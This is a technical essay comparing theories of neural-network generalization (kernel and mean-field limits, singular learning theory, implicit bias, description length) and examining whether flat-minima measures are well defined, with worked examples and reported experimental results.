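All five accounts are explanations of why neural networks generalize, but two of them are rivals only if they cannot both be true. Simon and colleagues call the current perspectives on deep learning "essentially all complementary", because each either seeks a mechanics of the training process or would benefit from one. If they are right, an experiment designed to choose between two theories may be unable to do so. But if two theories do conflict, calling them complementary hides a disagreement that evidence could resolve.

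### Four questions

We can check any pair of theories with four questions:

1. Do they explain the same quantity? Theories can share a word and little else. A network that memorizes random labels can compress its inputs heavily, as the information bottleneck account asks, without compressing the labels at all, as the minimum description length account asks.
2. Do they apply in the same regime? A regime covers the kind of network, its scaling, the amount of data and the stage of training.
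3. Do they work at the same level of detail? One theory may follow every weight, while another describes only the function that the trained network computes.
4. Do their claims contradict each other? A theorem states what follows if certain assumptions hold, so two correct theorems never do. A contradiction arises only when people claim that the assumptions hold, at least roughly, for the same real network.

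Two theories can conflict even when they explain something at different levels. Biologists have argued about this in explaining why insect colonies divide their labor. They can ask how the behavior evolved, what use it has now, how it develops in each insect or which hormones trigger it. The biologist Paul Sherman held that hypotheses compete only within one of these levels. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell replies in *Why integrative pluralism?* that processes at different levels can affect each other, so a scientist who studies one level and ignores the others may get the wrong answer even about that level.

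The same is true of neural networks. A compression account may describe only the final function, and an implicit bias account may describe only the training steps. If those steps never lead to functions with short descriptions, the compression account fails to explain that network, even though it contains no claim about the steps.

### Kernel and mean-field limits

Both theories describe how a wide network changes during training. They are compatible as theorems because they assume different scalings within a single mathematical family. But they contradict each other when applied to the same network, because one implies that the similarity between the features of two inputs stays fixed during training, and the other implies that it changes.

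Mitchell describes this pattern in biology. A causal model describes what would happen if nothing else interfered, so two models can be consistent with each other and still conflict when scientists apply them to a concrete case. One model of the division of labor relies on genetic differences between workers. It may suit honeybees but would often not apply to ants, because most ant colonies have far less genetic diversity. Biologists can keep several models, but Mitchell holds that honeybees and leaf-cutting ants each have only one true integrated explanation.

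For neural networks, the dispute is therefore about which limit better describes the networks people use. Simon and colleagues argue that feature learning requires at least that the hidden activations change, and they conclude that the kernel limit is "not the right one to study". They also cite evidence that language models stay close to their linearization during fine-tuning. The conclusion and the evidence are consistent if they concern different stages of training. Simon and colleagues compare lazy and rich training to the way a material deforms. A small force deforms it linearly and leaves its internal structure the same, while a larger force changes the structure. The same material can deform either way, and a language model may likewise need one theory for its initial training and another for fine-tuning.

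Both theories could also be wrong about a given network, so evidence against the kernel limit is not automatically evidence for the mean-field limit. Simon and colleagues treat it as an open question whether finite networks approximate infinite ones, as a grid of points approximates a smooth curve. They note that the theory cannot fully explain how well muP transfers learning rates between models, because the theory is asymptotic and the width of a real model is much smaller than the size of its dataset.

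### Singular learning theory and implicit bias

Implicit bias concerns the solution that training reaches. Singular learning theory, as *Understanding and inverse design of implicit bias in stochastic learning* (2026) summarizes it, studies how singularities affect generalization and Bayesian evidence, the probability that a model as a whole gives to the data. We cannot infer from a result about evidence which solution gradient descent will find. The two theories become rivals only if someone adds the assumption that training selects solutions in proportion to their posterior probability.

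Even then, they may agree. The linear unit with the training input (1, 2) and the target 5 has a line of zero-loss settings. The learning coefficient λ is ½ at every point on that line, so it does not favor any of them. If a Bayesian learner has a Gaussian prior centered on zero, with a variance of 1 for each parameter, and assumes that the target contains no noise, its posterior spreads along the line around (1, 2). For the new input (2, 1), its predictions have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.3, while gradient descent from zero always predicts 4.

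The apparent conflict comes from comparing a posterior over many possible parameter settings with a training run from a single starting point. Gradient descent moves the parameters straight toward the line without changing their position along it. If we draw the starting points from the same Gaussian distribution, the end points therefore have exactly the same distribution as the posterior.

A real conflict appears when we change the optimizer. The posterior depends on the model, the prior and the data, but not on the optimizer. Gradient descent and sign descent can reach different classifiers from the same training example, so one posterior cannot describe the results of both, and the general claim that training a network samples from the posterior is false.

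Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, defend a narrower claim. They model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which some places are harder to reach than others. They conclude that, with reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a distribution close to a tempered posterior, which gives the data more or less weight than Bayes' rule would, adjusted for which parameter values are accessible. This brings the two theories together, since an optimizer's bias is partly a matter of what it can reach. But the result only describes how SGD spreads out within a region, so the theories can still disagree about which of several distant regions it enters.

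### Description length and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory and the description length account are more similar than their different terms make them seem. Urdshals and colleagues start from the fact that any probability distribution over datasets gives a code. The free energy of a Bayesian learner is a negative log probability, so it is also a code length.

If Alice and Bob both use this learner and update it after every label, the total length of their prequential code is exactly F_n, so Watanabe's formula estimates how many bits they need. If they train their networks with SGD instead, the length depends on the optimizer, and the formula may not match it.

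The learning coefficient measures how fast the description length grows as we demand more precision, not the length itself. The table shows the difference for three excess losses, with a and b between −1 and 1. It gives the number of bits needed to identify the region of settings whose excess loss is within a given tolerance. A tolerance of 1/n corresponds to about n examples.

| Excess loss | λ | Bits at a tolerance of 0.001 | Bits at a tolerance of 0.0000001 |
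|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 1 | 10.3 | 23.6 |
| 100a² + b² | 1 | 13.6 | 26.9 |
| 1,000,000a² | ½ | 14.9 | 21.6 |

The first two losses have the same λ, but the one with more curvature always needs 3.3 more bits. The last loss has the lowest λ but the longest description at 1,000 examples. It needs fewer bits than a² + b² only beyond about 600,000 examples.

The two measures are related, and whether they compete depends on what people claim about them. The claims "networks with shorter descriptions generalize better" and "networks with lower learning coefficients generalize better" could give opposite rankings of the same two networks. In the Pythia experiments, Urdshals and colleagues measured how far they could compress a model before its loss rose by a fixed amount. Even at this finite tolerance, the results suggest that the rankings often agree in practice, so the two accounts look more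 like two ways of measuring complexity than rival explanations.

### Keeping models that contradict each other

Scientists sometimes keep contradictory models on purpose, a practice the philosopher Michael Weisberg named multiple-models idealization in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007). Rohwer and Rice explain in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (2013) that scientists want several things from a model, such as precision and generality, and improving one often makes another worse. Scientists therefore build several models and do not expect a single best one. The US National Weather Service, for example, uses three mutually inconsistent models because together they give the most accurate forecasts.

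Weisberg distinguishes this from Galilean idealization, in which scientists simplify a problem to make it solvable and plan to remove the simplification later. Infinite width resembles a Galilean idealization in that one could hope to correct for finite width step by step, although Yang and Hu's dichotomy implies that correcting the kernel equation does not turn it into mean-field theory. The two limits also show the kind of trade-off Weisberg had in mind, since kernel theory gives an explicit formula for the final predictions but leaves out feature learning, which mean-field theory includes without giving such a formula.

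Nuclear physics has a similar history. The liquid-drop model treats the atomic nucleus as a drop of incompressible fluid and helps explain how fission releases energy. When physicists realized that it left out important effects, they put it aside and developed the shell model instead of repairing it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*. The shell model arranges protons and neutrons in concentric shells, with "magic" numbers such as 2, 8 and 20.

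*Perspectival modeling* (Massimi 2018) sets out a problem that the philosopher Margaret Morrison used these models to raise. Both succeed, but they describe the same nucleus in incompatible ways. One response is that each is true from its own perspective. Morrison objected that this amounts to instrumentalism, the view that models are useful for calculation but do not describe what things are really like. Massimi replies that the problem mainly affects people who expect each model to describe a system's essential properties. Some models instead help scientists explore what might exist, and several incompatible models can do that together.

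I would not extend Morrison's problem to the two width limits as such, because each is true of networks with the matching scaling.

 

Researchers might use the kernel formula to predict a network's test error and mean-field theory to explain the features of the same network at the same stage of training. They might predict well this way, but they could not offer both theories as explanations of why the network generalizes, because the kernel theory requires fixed features and mean-field theory allows them to change.

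Philosophers disagree about how much contradiction science should tolerate. Massimi, in *Stéphanie Ruphy, 'Scientific Pluralism Reconsidered'*, describes a school of pluralists who accept inconsistent approaches, partly because two models may distort the same feature in different ways. Mitchell (2023), in *The landscape of integrative pluralism*, argues that the accounts scientists accept must not contradict each other, because all the sciences study one world, although partial models need not reduce to a single theory. Deulofeu and Suárez (2023) would make integration the preferred strategy only for a specific class of complex systems, unless scientists know more about the system or about how researchers study it. Nobody has shown that theories of neural networks will fit together in the way Mitchell recommends.

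### How far the claim of complementarity holds

Simon and colleagues use the word "complementary" to describe research programs. They expect some version of the compression view to hold, and they ask how the architecture and training process produce the compression. They respond similarly to the statistical view, which attributes generalization to a bias toward simple functions. They want to add a more detailed level of explanation to both views. They say researchers in singular learning theory share their goal but use different tools.

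This is plausible as a statement about research programs, but it does not imply that the theories are compatible. Two groups with the same goal can make incompatible predictions, and sharing a goal makes this more likely. Simon and colleagues themselves reject the kernel limit as a general picture of deep learning. Singular learning theory and implicit bias also conflict if someone claims that the posterior alone determines what training selects.

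Theories within one perspective can conflict more sharply than theories from different perspectives. Simon and colleagues ask whether deep learning minimizes some measure of complexity, and list Kolmogorov complexity, circuit complexity and weight norm as candidates. These measures can favor different functions, so training cannot in general minimize all of them. In Razin and Cohen's matrix example, every norm grows while the matrix approaches rank one, so complexity rises during training if measured by a norm but falls if measured by approximate rank.

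### Testing the boundary between regimes

Calling theories complementary can also protect them from refutation. When kernel theory fails on some network, a defender can say that the network was not in the kernel regime. If the kernel regime is defined as wherever kernel theory works, no result can count against the theory. Mitchell faces a version of this problem and insists that pluralism does not mean "anything goes", because some explanations of a concrete case are better than others.

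The defender has a good reply if the boundary is stated in advance and does not depend on whether the theory succeeds, because researchers can then test it. Chizat and colleagues' κ meets this requirement, since researchers can calculate it before training from the initial error, slope and curvature. If κ is very small, the network should stay close to its linearization, so a substantial change in its features over the training time covered by the result would count against the boundary. A lazy network with a large κ would not, because a small κ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary.

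Yang and Hu's exponents give a second test. In the NTK parameterization, the change in the features should shrink as 1/√N, where N is the network's width, so making a network four times as wide should halve the change. Under muP, the change should stay about the same. If it does not halve in the NTK parameterization between widths of 1,000 and 4,000, the theorem may still be true, but its limit does not describe networks of those sizes.

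The range where singular learning theory applies is less precisely known. Its formula holds when there are enough examples, but nobody has worked out how many a realistic network needs, so a defender can blame almost any failure on too small a dataset. For the nearly singular loss a²b² + 0.000001(a² + b²), the formula needed well over a million examples. A comparable estimate for a language model would let researchers distinguish a failure of the theory from a test with too few examples.

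## Checking that a quantity is well defined: the case of flat minima

Researchers can test a theory only if its quantities have definite values. Flatness was already a popular explanation of generalization when researchers showed that two versions of a network that give identical outputs can differ in sharpness by an arbitrarily large factor.

The flat-minima hypothesis is that flat solutions generalize better than sharp ones. The usual definition of flatness uses the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to every pair of parameters. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. Sharpness is often defined as the largest eigenvalue, and a solution is flat if its sharpness is low.

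### From short descriptions to batch size

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that flat minima generalize better. They called a minimum flat if it belongs to a large connected region of parameter space where the error stays roughly constant, and their argument was based on description length. At a distance x from a minimum with curvature h, the loss has risen by about ½hx². If we tolerate a rise of ε, we can round the parameter to any value within √(2ε/h) of the best one. Dividing the curvature by 100 makes this range ten times wider, which saves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, in describing that parameter. The minimum description length principle therefore favors flat minima.

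*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) describes a more geometric argument, in which the loss on new data may be a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. A shift of 0.1 raises the loss at the trained solution by 0.005 if the curvature is 1, but by 0.5 if it is 100.

The hypothesis became influential because of a practical problem with large batches. They let many processors share the work of each training step, but networks trained with them often did worse on test data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with Adam, in batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training set. They started each network from five random settings and trained until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they searched for the highest loss in a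 small box around the solution, in which each weight w could move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1). The table gives the rise in loss as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution.

| Network and data | Test accuracy: small / large batch | Sharpness: small / large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.0% / 97.8% | 1.2 / 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% / 59.5% | 1.4 / 311 |
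| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% / 77.3% | 29 / 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% / 87.3% | 8.7 / 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% / 46.5% | 30 / 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% / 57.8% | 13 / 422 |

Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the parameters out of sharp basins until they settle in a flat one, and that large-batch gradients have too little noise to do this.

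The large-batch solutions were sharper in all six networks, but a larger increase in sharpness did not always come with a larger loss of accuracy. On handwritten digits, sharpness rose by a factor of about 170 and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. In the shallow CIFAR-100 network, sharpness rose by a factor of 9 and accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Remedies such as data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, narrowed the difference in accuracy, but the large-batch solutions remained relatively sharp.

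Batch size also changes the number of steps. With 50,000 training images, a pass through the data takes 195 steps at a batch size of 256 but 10 at a batch size of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) examined this effect. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later work traced the accuracy difference to the smaller number of steps and eliminated it by adjusting that number. The survey also reports training on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without loss of accuracy. So large batches do not necessarily harm generalization, regardless of how they affect sharpness.

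### One function, many values of sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection. It already applies to the earlier example of a single linear hidden neuron, f(x) = abx. Suppose the only training example is the input 1 with the target 1, so the loss is (ab − 1)². Every setting with ab = 1 has zero loss and computes the same function, f(x) = x. At these settings, the Hessian is

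| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2b² | 2 |
| **b** | 2 | 2a² |

The Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and 2(a² + b²). The larger one, which measures sharpness, is 4 at (1, 1), about 200 at (10, 0.1) and about 2 million at (1000, 0.001). All three networks give the same output for every input, so they generalize equally well, although the second is about 50 times as sharp as the first.

The example also shows where the description length argument went wrong. Suppose we tolerate an excess loss of 0.01 when we round one parameter at a time. At (1, 1), we need both a and b to within 0.1. At (10, 0.1), we need b to within 0.01 but a only to within 1. So b takes 3.3 more bits, a takes 3.3 fewer, and the total is unchanged. The largest eigenvalue reflects only the parameter that needs more precision. Dinh and colleagues similarly argue that the Bayesian arguments behind flat minima use a measure of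 information that does not depend on the parametrization, whereas flatness does.

Training can reach the setting (10, 0.1), even if no one would choose it by hand. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant in this network. If it starts from (0.1, 0.1), it ends at (1, 1) with a sharpness of 4. If it starts from (10, 0), it ends very close to (10, 0.1) with a sharpness of 200. The final sharpness therefore depends on the starting weights and contains no information about the function.

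### Rescaling ReLU layers

The same thing happens in ReLU networks, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by c and dividing those of the next by c leaves the output unchanged. But it divides the Hessian entries for pairs of weights in the first of these layers by c², and multiplies those for pairs in the second by c². Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has equivalent settings with arbitrarily large sharpness.

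Counting the large eigenvalues instead of taking the largest one does not solve the problem, because in a network with several layers a suitable rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. Their number is at least the rank of the Hessian minus the number of weights in the smallest layer.

The definition by volume fails in the opposite way. In the network abx, the region with a loss below ε is a band around the curve ab = 1. At a given a, the band is 2√ε/a wide, and this width shrinks too slowly as a grows for the total area to be finite. Dinh and colleagues proved that the volume is also infinite for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero. By this definition, all such minima are infinitely flat, so volume cannot distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

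Keskar's measure, the worst loss in a small neighborhood, fails when one layer is tiny. A neighborhood of radius 0.001 around the point (0.001, 1000) contains (0, 1000), where the network outputs zero and the loss is 1. Keskar and colleagues also measured sharpness along 100 random directions, and Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar failure for that version in ordinary ReLU networks.

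Rescaling layers is only one way to change the coordinates. If we write θ = g(η) for any smooth, invertible g, the Hessian H at a minimum becomes JᵀHJ, where J is the Jacobian of g at that minimum. With one parameter, a g whose slope is 0.1 near one minimum and 1 near another divides the first curvature by 100 and leaves the second unchanged. We can therefore reverse which of two minima is flatter without changing the function the network computes at either one.

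Common training methods make such changes of coordinates. Weight normalization, for example, writes a weight vector as a separate length parameter times the direction v/‖v‖, so the length of v has no effect on the output. Multiplying v by 10 divides the curvature with respect to v by 100. Rescaling v can therefore make a minimum arbitrarily sharp or flat with respect to v without changing the function the network computes.

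### Repairing the definition

Adaptive sharpness, proposed by Kwon and colleagues in 2021, measures how much the loss can rise when each weight changes in proportion to its own size. If a and b can each change by up to 10%, their product can rise to 1.21 from either (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), so the worst loss is 0.044 in both cases. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that the measure does not change when individual weights are multiplied in any way that preserves the function. This covers the usual rescalings in ResNets and, approximately, in transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

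The worst loss when every weight can change by a fixed percentage can differ between networks that compute the same function. Suppose two neurons have the same input weight, 1, and output weights of 2 and −1. Together they compute the same function as one neuron with an output weight of 1 and an inactive one with an output weight of 0. If every weight can change by 10%, the worst loss is 0.37 for the first pair and 0.044 for the second.

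Adaptive sharpness also depends on the scale of the outputs. Doubling all of a classifier's outputs leaves its predicted classes unchanged but makes it more confident. If it already classifies the training data correctly, both the loss and the adaptive sharpness approach zero as the scale grows. Some researchers therefore divide the outputs by their standard deviation before measuring sharpness.

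Petzka and colleagues proposed relative flatness, usually for the last layer. For a network with one output, it is the sum of the squared weights in that layer times the sum of their curvatures. In the network abx, treating b as the last layer, this gives b² × 2a² = 2 at every setting with ab = 1. The measure therefore withstands rescaling of a whole layer, but it can change when we rescale a single neuron. Suppose two hidden neurons with values of ½ each have an output weight of 1. Relative flatness is then 2. If we multiply the first neuron's value by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, the function is the same but the relative flatness is 51. (Despite the name, higher values mean sharper solutions.)

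Fisher-based measures use the Fisher information matrix G, which describes how much the model's predicted probabilities change when its parameters change. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, define sharpness as

S = trace(G⁻¹H)

where H is the Hessian and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. At a minimum, a smooth change of coordinates multiplies G and H by the same factors, which cancel in S. This covers a much wider class of changes than rescaling, but the proof requires G to have an inverse. In the network abx it has none, because moving along the curve ab = 1 doesn't change the predictions. Dinh and colleagues noted that ReLU networks have the same problem, so the proof does not cover the networks that prompted the objection.

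Squared error raises a further difficulty. At any solution with zero training loss, H is a constant multiple of G. If G also has an inverse there, S equals that constant times the number of parameters, so S is the same at every such solution.

In practice, Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonal entries of G and add a small damping constant to avoid dividing by zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is only approximately invariant, but found that it tracked generalization on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 in ways that the ordinary Hessian trace did not. The table compares the measures on abx, with a damping constant of 0.01.

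| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) | A change that can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 4 | 200 | Rescaling a layer |
| Adaptive sharpness, 10% changes | 0.044 | 0.044 | Splitting a neuron into two that partly cancel |
| Relative flatness | 2 | 2 | Rescaling a single neuron |
| Fisher-based, practical estimate | 3.96 | 3.00 | Rescaling a layer, because of the damping |

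Another measure, the Fisher-Rao norm, multiplies each weight by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the sum of these products depends only on the network's outputs, the slope of the loss with respect to those outputs, and the number of layers. The norm therefore stays the same under any change to the weights that preserves the function within a given architecture. But it contains little information about the curvature around the solution, and it is zero if the network fits its targets exactly.

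### Large comparisons of many measures

A measure that depends on the coordinates can still be useful if training usually leads to similar coordinates. Experiments can test whether it is useful. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Its main analysis used CIFAR-10 and varied seven settings, such as depth, batch size and learning rate, with three values for each. This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks, which were trained to about the same training loss.

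Each measure was scored by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that it ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A second score averages τ over comparisons in which only one setting changes. The second score matters because a measure that detected only a network's depth, and ranked networks at random otherwise, would reach an overall τ of 0.36 but only 0.11 on the second score.

| Measure | Overall τ | Average with one setting changed |
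|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled by weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Sharpness, unscaled | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Path norm (a measure of weight size along paths through the network) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Fisher-Rao norm | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |

Sharpness did best overall, especially when scaled by weight size. Its τ of 0.48 means that it ranked about 74% of the pairs correctly. The Fisher-Rao norm did poorly even though it is invariant to rescaling, and its τ was −0.55 when only the depth changed. Invariance to rescaling is therefore not enough to make a measure predictive.

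*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected that averages hide failures. The researchers compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as networks with three and four layers, and trained ten networks at each setting. They made 1.6 million comparisons for 24 measures, using CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers, and looked at each measure's worst result instead of its average. Every measure had at least one pair of settings for which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

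A flatness measure scaled by weight size did well when the depth rose from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Almost all of its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10. It was hard to assess how well any measure handled changes in width, because only 328 of 4,000 pairs showed a difference in generalization larger than the random variation between runs.

Judging a measure by its worst case is a severe standard, because a measure tested on that many pairs is likely to fail somewhere. One failure refutes the claim that flatter networks always generalize better, but a flatness measure could still be useful under stated conditions. We would then need to know whether those conditions include the networks people use now.

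### Transformers and newer optimizers

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger models. They examined two versions of the hypothesis. The strong version predicts a high correlation between sharpness and test error, and the weak one predicts only that the flattest models generalize well.

Neither version held for 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%. The correlation was close to zero or negative, so in some comparisons the flattest models tended to have the highest error. Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and text, the flatter ones consistently did worse on sketches and other unusual images. Most of these versions had been trained further on ImageNet. For 50 versions of the language model BERT, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where the errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

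To find out whether model type, dataset size or incomplete training was responsible, they trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharpness and test error correlated strongly. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalized the outputs. For the transformers, it was −0.68 without normalization.

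Higher learning rates generally led to flatter solutions, which can go along with better generalization when a ResNet is trained from scratch. But when a model like CLIP is trained further, a high rate can destroy useful features it has already learned, so the solution is flatter and does worse on unusual images. The correlation between sharpness and generalization could change sign because the learning rate affects both.

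*Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis on Muon by training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with 64 runs for each optimizer. Within each optimizer, at a fixed learning rate, the generalization gap was correlated with two measures of sharpness, at 0.27 to 0.49 for the largest Hessian eigenvalue and 0.45 to 0.69 for adaptive sharpness. Even the highest of these correlations accounts for only about half of the variation in the gap (0.69² ≈ 0.48).

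The correlations did not carry over from one optimizer to another. When the learning rate decayed during training, the correlation the hypothesis predicts did not appear even within a single optimizer. The table gives average adaptive sharpness in hundredths and the gap in percentage points.

| Optimizer | Fixed rate: sharpness / gap | Decaying rate: sharpness / gap |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, with normalized weights | 0.82 / 7 | 0.71 / 6 |
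| SGD | 2.06 / 7 | 0.32 / 6 |
| Adam | 1.93 / 4 | 0.56 / 7 |

With a fixed learning rate, Adam's solutions were more than twice as sharp as Muon's but had a smaller generalization gap. With a decaying learning rate, Muon's solutions were the sharpest but had the highest validation accuracy, 94% compared with 92% for the other two optimizers. The results with the decaying rate matter more in practice because decay improved accuracy for every optimizer.

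Čović and colleagues suggest that adaptive sharpness still depends partly on the parameterization and that the hypothesis may hold for a better measure that no one has identified. That is possible, but a defender of the hypothesis has to name the measure before seeing the data, just as a defender of kernel theory has to state its regime in advance.

### Training for flatness

The studies so far measured sharpness after training. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced SAM, a method designed to reduce sharpness during training by finding parameters whose whole neighborhood has a low loss. At each step, SAM moves the parameters a short distance in a direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. SAM often improves test accuracy, and many researchers have taken this as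 evidence that flatness helps.

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, examined that inference for two-layer ReLU networks. They found three cases, depending on the architecture and the data:

- Flatness provably implies generalization.
- Some of the flattest solutions do not generalize, and neither do the solutions that sharpness-minimizing algorithms find.
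- Some of the flattest solutions do not generalize, but the algorithms still find solutions that do.

In the third case, low sharpness cannot fully explain the algorithms' success, because bad solutions are just as flat. Something else about the algorithms must lead them to the good ones.

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) measured how SAM affects sharpness. They trained networks under several conditions, using the same ten sets of starting weights and the same order of training examples in each. The table shows their averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy in the table is their test accuracy plus their generalization gap.

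| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Data augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The networks with the best test accuracy were the sharpest by both measures, and SAM alone roughly tripled the Fisher-Rao norm. But both measures approach zero as the training loss does, so part of the difference between the baseline and the networks trained with augmentation is probably because the augmented networks fit their training data less closely. Comparing the baseline with SAM alone is fairer because both networks reached 100% training accuracy, although their losses could still differ.

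In a smaller experiment in the same study, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate two circles of points, one inside the other, and gradually narrowed the gap between them. All the networks classified both the training and test points perfectly, but sharpness rose as the gap shrank. When the researchers randomized labels instead, sharpness rose far more and test accuracy generally fell. A sharp solution can therefore result from memorization or from learning a correct but tight boundary, and we can't tell which from sharpness alone.

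### Correlation, cause and explanation

"Flat minima generalize better" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that flatness correlates with generalization. This correlation holds for some groups of networks, such as ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, but not for others, such as vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Finding it in one group gives little reason to expect it in another unless we know why it occurs.

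If flatness causes generalization, changing flatness alone would change test performance. Rescaling a trained network tests this for sharpness measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, which can rise from 4 to 200 while the test error stays the same. Dinh and colleagues' argument therefore shows that this kind of sharpness in a finished network does not cause its test performance. It leaves open whether pushing training toward flat regions leads to better functions.

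SAM provides some evidence about that second causal claim, but a training method changes many things besides sharpness. Jiang and colleagues faced the same problem in their observational study, because a setting such as the learning rate might affect sharpness and generalization separately. They calculated how much a measure still helps predict which of two networks generalizes better once up to two of the settings are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest score for sharpness scaled by weight size was 0.054, compared with 0.164 for a hypothetical measure equal to the true generalization gap plus a little noise. This makes a simple common cause less likely, but five other settings could still be responsible.

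An explanation based on flatness must say why training reaches flat solutions and why flat solutions predict well on the data in question. Andriushchenko and colleagues show how much depends on the data by studying a network whose output is the sum of uᵢvᵢxᵢ over the inputs. Under certain assumptions, one version of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute values of the products uᵢvᵢ, and another equals the largest of them. For a solution with products (1, 0, 0, 0) and one with (½, ½, ½, ½), the sums are 1 and 2, so the solution that uses a single input is flatter by the first version. The largest values are 1 and ½, so the solution that uses all four inputs is flatter by the second. Which version predicts generalization depends on whether the true rule uses few inputs or many, which can't be determined by a theorem about flatness.

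Dziugaite and colleagues give a related example, the support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximizes the margin. A valid bound on its error uses the length of the weight vector, although doubling that length after training changes none of its classifications. When its conditions hold, the bound can predict the error correctly because the data and the training rule determine both the length and the error. So a quantity can help predict error without causing it, but the prediction fails if someone changes the quantity directly.

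### An invariance check for any quantity

The history of flatness suggests a procedure that works for any quantity that supposedly accounts for generalization:

1. List the changes that leave the network's function the same. In a ReLU network, these include reordering neurons, rescaling neurons or layers, splitting a neuron in two and adding an inactive neuron. For a classifier, add changes that preserve only the predicted classes, such as doubling every output.
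2. Apply each change to a trained network and confirm that its outputs, or its predicted classes, are the same as before. Then recompute the quantity. If it changes, it cannot by itself determine test accuracy.
3. Repeat the test with the estimate that researchers use in practice. Damping or a diagonal approximation can destroy an invariance that the exact definition has.
4. Check that the quantity still differs between functions that generalize well and functions that do not. Volume flatness is the same for all equivalent networks, but only because it is infinite for nearly every minimum.
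5. If the quantity fails, either restrict the claim to a stated parameterization and training procedure, or take the lowest value among all equivalent settings.

For the network abx, we can make sharpness well defined by taking its lowest value over all settings of a and b that compute the same function. Rescaling a and b can lower the sharpness 2(a² + b²) to 4|ab| but no further, and this minimum depends only on the function. In a large network, the lowest value could be difficult to find because there are many more equivalent settings to search.

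The check applies to claims about how well a finished function generalizes, and claims about training have different requirements. The neural tangent kernel also fails the second step. For the input 1, its value in abx is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). This is not a defect, because kernel theory assumes a particular parameterization. Gradient descent depends on the coordinates, and errors do shrink faster at the second setting. Sharpness is also legitimately used in claims about training, because it limits the learning rate at which gradient descent remains stable. The learning coefficient, as shown earlier, passes the second step for smooth changes of coordinates with smooth inverses.

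## Finding experiments on which the theories disagree

An experiment can help us choose between two theories only if they predict different results for it. Much of the familiar evidence does not meet this condition. For example, all five theories allow a network to predict well after training on real labels and badly after training on random ones, so another such result would not favor any of them. The table lists three questions on which they differ.

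| Theory | Can a trained network do better than its own fixed kernel? | Does it matter how we find a fit to the data? | Does the noise in SGD matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel limit | No, both make the same predictions | Somewhat, because random sampling leads to a related but different kernel | No |
| Mean-field theory | Yes, if learned features suit the task | Probably, because features depend on how the neurons move | No, it vanishes as the steps shrink |
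| Singular learning theory | No answer | No, if training samples from the posterior | Only as a way of sampling from the posterior |
| Implicit bias | No single answer | Yes | Yes if the bias comes from noise, no if it comes from the gradient itself |
| Compression: simplicity bias | No answer | No | No |
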